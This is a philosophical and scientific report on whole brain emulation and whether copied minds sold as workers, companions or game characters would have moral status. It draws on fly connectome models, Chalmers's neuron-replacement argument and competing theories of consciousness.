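# Emulated minds as property: the moral status and protection of brain emulations used as workers, companions and game characters

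## What a brain emulation is and how one could come to be sold

A brain emulation is software that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. Many people call this "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the most complete attempts so far involve the fruit fly. Human emulations have long appeared in science fiction, and people have written about their economics since the 1990s, because a person or company could own, copy and sell a brain that exists as a file.

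Suppose a company scans a good accountant's brain and rents out copies by the hour. In qntm's short story *Lena*, a man's brain scan makes a compliant worker, and anyone may copy it because courts have ruled that he had no right to restrict its use.

Another company sells a copied mind as a sexual companion, perhaps after altering it to desire whoever buys it. The buyer can pause it or restore it to its state on the day of purchase.

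A games studio puts a copied mind into a character whom players can wound. The studio has turned up the pain settings, so the character feels a cut more sharply than the person who was copied would have.

In this report, the original is the person or animal whose brain was scanned. The scan file is the stored data, from which an emulation can be started any number of times. Each running copy is an instance, with its own course of experience. The owner is whoever has legal or practical control over the file and the machines that run it.

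Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. A car has no moral status, so someone who smashes a parked car wrongs its owner but not the car. Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for that being.

### Emulation and simulation

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which also matches how the system does it.

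Sandberg and Bostrom define emulation formally. A system's state x changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that also takes in the input I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). The system's output depends on its state. A second system, with rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. No copy of a brain could meet this standard exactly, since brains are probably chaotic and tiny differences would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. An instance would then act as the original might have acted, but not necessarily exactly as the original did.

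*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate that person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would draw on the memory trace itself, or report that there was none.

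### How one would be made

To emulate an animal's brain, researchers first record its neurons in action while the animal is alive. Technicians later fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so with present methods a human original would be dead before the first instance of the emulation started. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses and use the map and the recordings to set the numbers in them. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and to surroundings, so that it receives sensory input and can control movement.

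Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes would in principle be enough to emulate it, and that researchers could have both without understanding how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness. A company could therefore build a working emulation and know no more than its customers about what, if anything, it felt.

It is harder to say how small the parts must be. Sandberg and Bostrom use an eleven-level scale, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the workshop. From level 5 to level 11, each level adds detail to the previous one.

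| Level | What the model keeps track of |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level modules that process information |
| 2 | Brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity in groups of neurons |
| 4 | The firing of neurons and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages across cell membranes |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
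| 8–9 | The structure of protein complexes and where they sit in the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9. They all assumed what physicists call scale separation, which here means that the brain has a level below which the details can be ignored. A programmer can similarly ignore the currents in a chip because the logic of the program does not depend on their exact course. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the choice of detail as a central unresolved question.

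### What the fly models can do

The best evidence on how well a brain can be emulated from its wiring alone comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They modelled each of the 127,400 neurons in a connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, about the simplest model of a neuron that still fires.

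Signals from excitatory neurons raise such a unit's voltage, signals from inhibitory neurons lower it, and the voltage always drifts back toward its resting level. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the unit fires, sending a signal to every neuron downstream. Its voltage then resets, and it briefly does not respond to inputs. In the fly model the resting level is −52 millivolts, the threshold is −45, and the pause lasts 2.2 milliseconds. Between firings the voltage v follows the equation dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest))/T, where g is the combined effect of incoming signals and T, here 20 milliseconds, sets how fast the voltage drifts back.

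The team gave every neuron the same settings. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. The sending neuron's likely transmitter determined whether the strength was positive or negative. The constant was the only number the team fitted. They chose it so that a given stimulus to the sugar-sensing neurons drove one motor neuron, which helps the fly extend its proboscis to feed, at about 80% of its maximum.

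The model did remarkably well for such a crude one. When the team stimulated the sugar neurons, the feeding neuron fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of 100. Experiments confirmed 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could check. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because many of the checks were on cell types that have no effect on the proboscis, and a lack of effect is easy to predict. Without those checks, the figure is 84%.

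The mistakes show what a connectome leaves out. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a neuroscientist's guide to the craze for games and stunts built on fly connectomes, points out that the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strongly each synapse acts, how long its signal takes, or the neurons' electrical properties. It also omits chemical signals that spread beyond the synapse. Shiu and colleagues traced one wrong prediction to a cell type that probably works through such signals. Their model also does not learn, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. Inhibiting a neuron that is already silent changes nothing in the model, whereas inhibiting the same neuron in a living brain might release a chain of activity.

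A human emulation with the same gaps would have a person's wiring but little of the chemistry through which hunger or arousal changes what that person does. It would be a partial emulation, meaning one that runs but lacks or distorts some functions of the original's brain. If emulations ever go on sale, I expect the early ones to be partial.

It would be surprising, that is, if the first ones for sale were complete.

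In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, gave the fly model a body. Andregg (2026) announced the result for the company in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches the score from the 2024 tests of taste and grooming circuits in a model without a body. Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a much more modest account. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to groom and starts eating, but separate controllers trained to imitate real flies produce its steps. The brain model only steers them, through a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain. The team chose by hand how strongly each of these should act on the body. What the fly sees hardly affects what it does, and the company calls its vision "decorative".

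Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington soon showed that the walking proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the team connected a worm's connectome, of some 300 neurons, to a simulated fly body and trained the combination until it walked. Philip Shiu, who by then led engineering at Eon, conceded that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

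Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* by leaving out the training. They used a map of 172,433 neurons in a female fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, and took the neuron settings from the 2024 model. Two fixed rules connected the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly got around obstacles to reach 95% of the odour sources in the test arenas. This fell to 18% when the team changed which neurons were connected but kept each neuron's number of connections, and to 2% when they replayed the fly's leg commands with its senses off. So both the particular wiring and feedback from the senses matter.

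Even so, the simulation is still some way from being a copy of a fly. When the team used the map unaltered, an odour activated 68% of the cells in the fly's centre for smell memory, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. To get a realistic response, they had to reduce one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. They also had to add an electrical connection by hand before signals in the escape circuit reached its muscle neuron.

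Maps of brains are improving faster than models of them. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date by number of neurons and say that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach".

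The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, the capacity of two billion one-terabyte drives. Recording brain activity is even further behind, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Supercomputers have run networks nearly the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and didn't reproduce any person's actual wiring.

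The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes another approach, a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. However well such a model predicted the data, it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense unless it also reproduced the brain's inner workings.

### Why a copied mind would attract buyers

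The first copy of a human brain would be very expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm connectome and costs roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of larval zebrafish. Prices would have to fall very far before any company tried it.

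Once a brain has been scanned, its emulation can be copied without another scan. The map of the male fly took a partnership of research groups a decade to make, and now anyone can download it. The 2024 fly model runs on an ordinary processor and takes about five minutes to simulate one second of the fly's time. The design in *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a connectome of 166,700 neurons onto a single reprogrammable chip. A human emulation would need far more hardware and might stay expensive to run for years. But whoever had paid for the scan would have good reason to spread its cost over as many instances as the market would take, as software companies do with the cost of writing a program.

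Emulations would also attract buyers because they can be controlled. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* notes that digital people, like other software, could run at different speeds, in surroundings that work however their designers want. An instance has only the senses, body and surroundings its owner supplies, and it cannot leave. The owner can also alter the activity of its neurons directly. Shiu and colleagues switched off 200 neurons in their model, one at a time, to find out which mattered for feeding, and they could simulate a bitter taste by setting a firing rate. Someone with the same access to a human emulation could manipulate whatever neurons carry pain.

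A seller would not need to know what an emulation experiences, if anything. Among their criteria of success, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can fill a social role, for example by doing every task in some human job, from one that has the subjective experiences the original would have had. They think the first can be achieved without any strong assumption about the nature of minds, while the second assumes that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Customers of an emulated accountant could check the books without knowing whether it has experiences, a question that Sandberg and Bostrom deliberately left to philosophers.

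## Whether a faithful emulation has moral status

The easiest case is a faithful emulation, one that can think, want and do everything its original could. If even a perfect copy of the accountant's mind had no moral status, a damaged copy would hardly have any. The argument for the perfect copy is short:

1. The original has moral status.
2. A being's moral status depends only on its psychology and its social relationships.
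3. The emulation has the same psychology as the original, and nothing about its social relationships justifies a lower status.
4. The emulation therefore has the same moral status as the original.

Nobody disputes that the accountant has moral status. Most of the disagreement is about whether the copy shares the accountant's psychology, which here includes the capacity to feel. A program might do the accounts and complain of a headache without feeling anything.

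### Why material and origin should not count

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) give a general version, the "no-relevant-difference argument", in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must justify this. Some possible artificial beings do not differ from humans in any relevant respect, so they deserve similar consideration.

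This conclusion would hold even if no program on an ordinary computer ever qualified, because Schwitzgebel and Garza count artificially grown brains among the possibilities. It applies to emulations only if we add the claim that a copied human brain running as software is one of these beings.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's Difference Test puts the burden of proof on the emulation's owner. A firm that gives its human accountants weekends off but runs their copies without a break would have to name a difference that justifies this. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the test with demanding that people who rank humans by skin colour or ancestry say why these should matter.

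Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social differences could justify a difference in moral status. They point out that every well-known modern secular account of moral status rests on such properties: Kantians look to rational capacities, utilitarians to pleasure and pain, and others to relationships. An Aristotelian might reply that an artificial being has a different purpose from a human one, but Schwitzgebel and Garza find this reply unattractive unless some psychological or social difference comes with the difference in purpose. A believer might reply that God gave humans a higher status, to which they answer that a god who ranked psychologically and socially identical beings unequally would be morally deficient.

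An emulation might have no family, citizenship or legal standing, and its owner could cite this as a relevant difference between it and a human. But the owner, or the law that favours the owner, may have caused that isolation. If isolation lowered a being's moral status, people could lower anyone's status by cutting them off. The argument for the emulation's moral status therefore works only if isolation imposed in this way does not count as a relevant difference.

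Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put the same idea into two principles. Two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of (the first principle) and however they came into existence (the second). The second is familiar from medicine, where a child conceived in a laboratory has the same status as any other child. Both principles apply only to beings that have the same experiences, so neither can show that an emulation has any.

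### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The main argument that a faithful emulation would have experiences comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He is a functionalist about consciousness, which means he thinks that whether a system is conscious depends on what its parts do, not on what they are made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes a system's functional organisation by listing its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on one another and on inputs. In his view, two systems with the same organisation at a fine enough level of detail would have the same experiences. A faithful emulation is meant to match a brain in this way.

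Chalmers argues against the view that a silicon copy of him with the same organisation would feel nothing. He starts by supposing that the view is true, then imagines a series of small steps from himself to the copy.

Chalmers imagines a surgeon replacing one of his neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did. Tiny converters turn the chemical and electrical signals around the chip into digital ones and back. The surgeon then replaces a neighbouring neuron and removes the converters between the two chips. The surgeon continues until no neurons are left. Since each new part does what the old one did, Chalmers behaves the same way throughout and says the same things about what he feels.

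He had rich experiences at the start and, by supposition, has none at the end. Either they vanished all at once or they faded.

If conscious experience vanished all at once as chips replaced a brain's neurons one by one, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a whole field of experience. A surgeon could then switch that experience on and off by swapping the neuron and the chip. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known fundamental law of nature has jumps of this kind.

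If the experiences faded, somebody in the middle of the series would have dim experiences without knowing it. Chalmers calls this person Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red uniforms but sees a tepid pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. He is rational and nothing in him is malfunctioning, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the experiences most likely stay as they were.

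Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, extends the argument to software. A computer process that exchanges radio signals with the rest of the brain can replace each neuron in turn, until the whole brain runs on the computer. He assumes that a computer can calculate what every relevant part of the brain does. If it can't, a faithful emulation is impossible.

Chalmers offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof, and critics have attacked both halves of it. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, warn against assuming that a sudden change always needs a sudden cause. At a bifurcation, a tiny change in a system's settings tips it into a different pattern of behaviour. Chalmers had anticipated something like this, and wrote that the large change in such systems is steep but still continuous, so there would be intermediate cases such as Joe. But those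 cases might fall within a very narrow range, perhaps within the replacement of a single neuron. If so, nobody would spend long in Joe's position.

In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen considers Chalmers's argument the strongest for the view that consciousness does not depend on what a mind is made of, and resists it partly by appealing to vagueness. If consciousness has borderline cases, as baldness does, some of the people in the series may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly not, and it is less obvious that they would be making an absurd mistake.

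A simpler worry is that Chalmers's evidence that rational beings are not wrong about all their experiences comes from creatures with ordinary brains. Someone who thinks neurons are special would expect this to stop being true once the neurons are replaced. The argument still makes that position harder to accept, because its defenders must grant that a person could lose all feeling while sincerely describing a headache, and that no conversation would reveal the loss.

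### Simulated storms and living bodies

In 1980, John Searle considered a case much like this one, in which a man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes to reproduce the firing pattern of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes would have the form of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to cause a mind. He thought a computer simulation would also lack that power, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, makes the same point with a simulated stomach, which cannot break down food because that takes real acids and enzymes.

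Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but replies that simulation preserves some other properties. A simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is purely a matter of organisation. The storm example doesn't show which kind of property consciousness is. Chalmers relies on the replacement argument to show that simulation preserves it, while Searle relies on the oddity of conscious water pipes to show that it doesn't. Chalmers answers that it seems just as odd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, even though they do.

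Searle objected to the idea that running the right program is enough for understanding. But as Schwitzgebel and Garza note, he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand English or Chinese. His objection leaves open whether a machine that physically reproduced the brain's causal powers would be conscious, but it applies directly to an emulation running on rented servers.

Others think consciousness needs an immaterial soul. Schwitzgebel and Garza, following Alan Turing, reply that whatever gives human beings their souls might also give souls to artificial beings.

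The neuroscientist Anil Seth holds in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely a property of living things than of computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a related view, held by enactivists, in its classification of objections to digital consciousness. Enactivists emphasize that an organism makes and maintains its own parts, as a cell does when it rebuilds its membrane and enzymes, and some of them think consciousness comes from this self-production. An emulation might include a simulated body with a simulated heartbeat, but the owner's technicians, rather than the emulation itself, build and repair the chips it runs on.

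Chalmers's example of the surgeon does not quite answer this, because the patient still has a living body after the last neuron is replaced with a chip. But the surgeon could go on to replace the organs too. If the artificial organs sent the chips the same signals as the old ones, the patient would go on talking as before, and Seth would have to say when the experiences stopped.

Chalmers also has a more general reply to theories that tie consciousness to biology. He argues that nobody knows how either a silicon system or a brain could be conscious, and that "the gap is just as wide in both cases". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, takes Seth's position seriously but thinks that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) goes further and suggests that an artificial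 system might be a self-maintaining individual. According to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical reading of Seth's main paper on the subject, he is open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". But an emulation whose owner supplies its power, repairs and surroundings seems a poor candidate for a self-maintaining individual.

Another biological objection is that a faithful emulation may not be possible. *From cacophony to hierarchy* discusses Milinkovic and Aru's argument that brains compute in a way that ordinary digital machines do not. In their view, brains combine the discrete firing of neurons with a continuous, analogue layer, and a model that leaves out that layer loses something that matters to the computation. If they are right, it may be very hard to find the scale separation that Sandberg and Bostrom say whole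 brain emulation needs. A company might then sell something that talked like the accountant but was not a faithful copy, and the argument from sameness would not apply to it.

### What the hardware might decide

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives the most specific reason to doubt that an emulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts together constrain one another's past and future states in ways that the parts separately do not. The measure of this is called Φ (phi).

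Φ depends on how the hardware's parts physically affect one another, whatever program they run. Neurons in the cortex form dense loops, but the circuits of a conventional processor mostly pass signals among small modules. Under the theory, the machine therefore counts as many separate fragments, each with very little Φ, and would be no more conscious when running a perfect emulation of the accountant than when running a spreadsheet. A chip whose physical connections matched those of a brain might have a high Φ and be conscious.

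Supporters of the theory therefore reject Chalmers's principle. Suppose an owner moves an emulation from brain-like chips to ordinary servers overnight. In the morning it has the same memories, gives the same answers and complains about the same headache. According to the theory, it no longer experiences anything, including the headache. It would then be making Joe's mistake in an extreme form, although Chalmers finds it easier to imagine a system being so wrong about its experience when it has none at all than when it has some.

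The thought experiment doesn't refute the theory, whose supporters accept this result. If the theory is right, an owner could create or remove a being that feels by buying different hardware, and customers wouldn't notice.

### Minds that can be copied and reset

*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) raises a very different objection. Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, argues that nothing fully controlled by a program can be conscious, because anyone with the file can copy it, reset it and run it again. An organism can't be paused or backed up. It keeps learning and forgetting, and can never return exactly to an earlier state. The essay is about AI, but an emulation is software too, so the same argument would rule out consciousness in every emulation.

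Copyability is a poor test of consciousness because it depends partly on what equipment exists. If someone invented the teletransporter Chalmers discusses, which builds a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person, people would still be conscious. An emulation would not start to feel because its owner deleted the backups and sealed the machine so that nobody could read its memory. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply similarly to the objection that artificial beings are too easy to replace, arguing that someone could make artificial beings as unique and fragile as humans.

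Belrose could answer that copying is only a symptom of the real problem, which is the program's complete control over the machine. An emulation's next state follows from its present state and its inputs. But if brains obey physical laws, much the same may be true of them, apart from any randomness those laws allow. And if unpredictability were what mattered, a programmer could add random noise to an emulation.

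Copying affects how bad it is to destroy an instance. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, one of which dies ten minutes later. They think this is less of a tragedy than the death of someone who never split. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, describes two neighbours who make annual backups and are stipulated to be conscious, and argues that our ideas of identity and death don't yet fit such beings. Neither discussion treats copying as evidence that a being isn't conscious.

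Belrose also rejects the principles about material and origin, pointing out that nobody builds bridges out of breadsticks and that only history separates a real banknote from a forgery. But breadsticks make bad bridges because they break, whereas the principle about material compares beings that already function and feel alike. A forged note is worthless because a banknote's value depends on who issued it, but a toothache hurts regardless of its history.

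History matters to some mental states. If an emulation remembers getting married, the wedding was its original's, and one might say that this isn't a real memory. But people with false memories are still conscious. Belrose's contrast between organisms that develop by themselves and machines that people design also fits emulations badly. Nobody designed the accountant's wiring, which grew in an embryo and changed over decades of life before the scan recorded it.

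Belrose also has a practical worry. Shulman and Bostrom have argued that digital minds could live good lives on far fewer resources than humans need, which would be a powerful reason to favour them when resources are scarce. Belrose concludes that we should reject the principles that lead to this preference. The worry is a good reason to be careful about creating such minds in large numbers, but it is not evidence about whether they would feel anything.

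### Status without feeling

Suppose the sceptics are right and a faithful emulation feels nothing. Some philosophers think it could still have moral status.

*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) starts from John Rawls's political philosophy, in which a person in the political sense is anyone with two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is worth doing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. They do not think that current AI systems have these powers, or that future ones will acquire them by accident.

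If the two moral powers consist in how a being reasons and acts, a faithful emulation of an adult would seem to have both from the start. The copied accountant could recognise an unfair contract and could want to give up accountancy to paint. It would then be a person in Rawls's sense even if it had no conscious experiences.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar stress that the moral powers belong to someone who exercises them over a complete life, and they doubt that a system lasting a few minutes could be a person, even if it were sentient. An emulation starts with a lifetime of memories, but its owner may delete it the same day. If personhood depended on how long an instance ran, owners could avoid creating persons by keeping every run short. A better test would be how long the instance could have run if its owner had let it.

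Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour working out from scratch what natural and artificial persons would owe one another. They do not want to give artificial persons exactly the rights that humans have, because artificial persons differ too much from humans in what keeps them in existence and in why they cooperate.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, claim only that a system with a "functional self" should count as a candidate for moral status while we remain uncertain about consciousness. Such a system has memories that it treats as its own, a picture of itself, goals, and a way of telling what belongs to it from what belongs to others, and these work together to guide what it does. A system with the memories, beliefs and goals of a historical person, all playing the same roles, would have the same functional self as that person, and each running copy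 would be a separate candidate. A faithful emulation closely fits this description. Yoshizawa and Kanai rely on theories of welfare in which getting what one wants, or carrying out one's projects, can be good for a being whether or not it feels anything.

Opponents of these theories include Hoel and Aguirre (2026), who hold in *The Rights Monster* that human-like rights require consciousness. They focus on current AI, which they think is unlikely to be conscious because of its architecture, and they do not rule out artificial consciousness altogether. But their requirement would also deny such rights to an emulation that was not conscious.

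The disagreement matters more for some products than for others. If emulations feel nothing, turning up a game character's pain settings hurts nobody, but forcing an emulated accountant to work might still wrong it, because it has plans of its own and its owner is overriding them.

### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about how likely digital minds were. The respondents were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other 4 reported no specific expertise. A "digital mind" meant any computer system capable of subjective experience, and for most questions it also had to have at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

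Participants gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, 73% that someone will eventually create one, and 50% that one will exist by 2050. They thought brain simulations, which include whole brain emulations, were the kind of system most likely to be capable of experience, but that another kind was more likely to come first.

| Kind of system | Median chance that some could have experiences | Median chance of being the first digital mind |
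|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as brain-inspired or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind is ever created | – | 20% |

The low figure for brain simulations in the last column mostly reflects engineering and funding obstacles. Participants mentioned the disappointing record of large brain simulation projects and the far greater investment in machine learning. Some thought AI might speed up work on emulation.

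They were much more doubtful that a computer system could have welfare without experience, and their median estimate of the chance was 10%. Few of the doubters engaged with the published arguments for the possibility, and some said they had hardly thought about the question before.

These numbers come from people interested in digital minds, so they shouldn't be taken as the view of philosophers or neuroscientists in general. Most participants had some connection to communities that take digital minds seriously, such as effective altruism or AI safety, and Caviola and Saad warn that this may have raised the estimates. They also cite a 2020 survey in which only 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward functionalism about consciousness, though it was still the most popular view. Someone who rejects functionalism can still think conscious emulations are possible, but loses the main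 reason to expect them.

The public may be harder to convince. The survey report describes a study by Ladak and Caviola in which participants imagined a future where all relevant experts were sure that certain very human-like systems, such as whole brain emulations, had experiences. Most participants still doubted that these systems would have much experience.

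## Partial and damaged emulations

The argument for giving a faithful emulation the same moral status as its original depends on the two having the same psychology. A partial or damaged emulation lacks some of that psychology, so its owner could accept the argument and still claim that it is less than a person.

### Why the first ones would have gaps

More accurate emulations cost more, and *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes many places where a builder could save money. One is the software search for synapses in the scan. Running the software for longer finds more synapses, but with diminishing returns. Proofreaders' work on a map of a fruit fly larva's brain suggests that the map misses some. If memories lie in the synapses, the same mistake in a map of a human brain could erase or distort them, and the emulation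 would start with amnesia.

A computer also has to advance the model in small time steps. Halving the length of each step roughly doubles the computation, but steps that are too long make neurons fire in sync when they shouldn't. Builders can reduce computation further by storing each number less precisely.

They would have good reason to economise. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the cost of running a human emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, at up to about five times the speed of a living brain. At the lowest cost and highest speed, an hour of the accountant's subjective time would cost about $4,000.

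Other gaps would arise because nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs. Molecular detail may matter, and *Biostasis*, a roadmap for research on preserving people for possible revival, says that a key bottleneck is the shortage of data for whole-brain maps that also record molecules.

A perfect copy could also become mentally ill. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) argue that anything that reproduces all the functions of a human brain also reproduces its tendency to mental disorder. Flaws in construction would increase that tendency. Linssen and Koene think that cheap emulations might develop disorders no human has had.

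A gap here means a difference from the original, not from an average person. If the accountant was dyslexic, a faithful copy would be too. Linssen and Koene propose comparing each emulation with its original on a wide range of tests, from remembering shapes to retelling stories and recalling personal events. A firm that sells emulated accountants might test only their arithmetic. No standard set of tests exists, and Linssen and Koene say that even a comprehensive one could not prove that a copy was faithful.

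| Kind of partial emulation | How it could come about |
|---|---|
| Lost memories | The tracing software misses synapses |
| No language | The model gets the brain's language areas wrong |
| No new learning | The simulated synapses never change, as in the 2024 fly model |
| Disordered thought | Many small errors add up across the brain |
| A blend of several brains | Builders fill the gaps in one scan with averages from others |
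| Part of a brain run alone | A customer needs, or can afford, only one function |

### What each loss leaves

People with amnesia, dementia or any other impairment have the same moral status as everyone else. If an owner claims that missing memories or abilities lower an emulation's status, one can ask whether the same loss would lower a human's. This comparison can show how much moral status a being that feels would keep after losing some other ability, but not whether an emulation feels anything.

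Memory loss weakens an emulation's claim to moral status less than other kinds of damage do. A copy of the accountant that had forgotten its children could still enjoy music, dread going to work and want a different career. It would be sentient if a faithful copy would be, and it would keep both of the moral powers that Rawls requires of a person. If the loss seriously harmed the copy, that would be a reason for more concern about it.

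The inability to learn is more disabling. After an operation for epilepsy in 1953, the American patient Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still held conversations, did crosswords and learned new hand movements, although he didn't remember practising them. An emulation with fixed synapses could not learn even the movements. It could act on the aims it inherited but could hardly revise them after new experiences, so one of the two moral powers would be weaker. Boredom would be just as unpleasant for the accountant while it lasted, though an owner might see an advantage in the accountant not remembering it the next day.

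An emulation without language would lose the easiest way to tell anyone how it felt. Babies can't say how they feel, and as late as the 1980s some surgeons operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain. Adults can also be unable to say how they feel. The neuroscientist Adrian Owen's group put patients whom doctors presumed to be in a vegetative state into a brain scanner and asked them questions, telling them to imagine playing tennis for yes and finding their way around a house for no. The philosopher Jonathan Birch told 80,000 Hours that some gave clear answers. Leonardo's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a review of Birch's book of that name, mentions a patient who later revived and wondered why her doctors had presumed she would feel no pain.

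An emulation that gives no output might be in a similar state. Its owner could examine it more easily than a hospital can examine a patient's brain, because the computer holds the activity of every simulated neuron. But Linssen and Koene point out that nobody can yet tell, in general, what such activity means.

Disordered thought affects planning and reasoning more than feeling. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), Bradley and Saad imagine an emulation called Emma, whose mind at one stage of her development resembles a dream or a psychosis. They think she would plausibly have fragmented sensations, emotions and conscious thoughts at that stage. People having nightmares feel real fear, as do many people in psychosis. An emulation in such a state could suffer even though it could not agree to a contract or pursue a career.

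Dementia can combine several of these losses. Someone who can no longer follow a bank statement or remember a daughter's name may still enjoy a song and fear a stranger. Their family ties remain, and the wishes they expressed before they became ill still matter. A damaged emulation might have the same claims to comfort, and the person it was copied from might have left wishes about how others should treat it.

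A blended emulation has no single original. Emma's builders start with the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, and her mind is at first so incoherent that Bradley and Saad hesitate to say she has beliefs or desires. They also find it unclear whether she is conscious at this stage, although her likeness to a human brain suggests that she is. No human comparison fits well, but children also have a mixed inheritance, and what we owe them doesn't depend on how closely they resemble either parent. If a blended emulation can suffer or make plans, lacking a single original doesn't change that.

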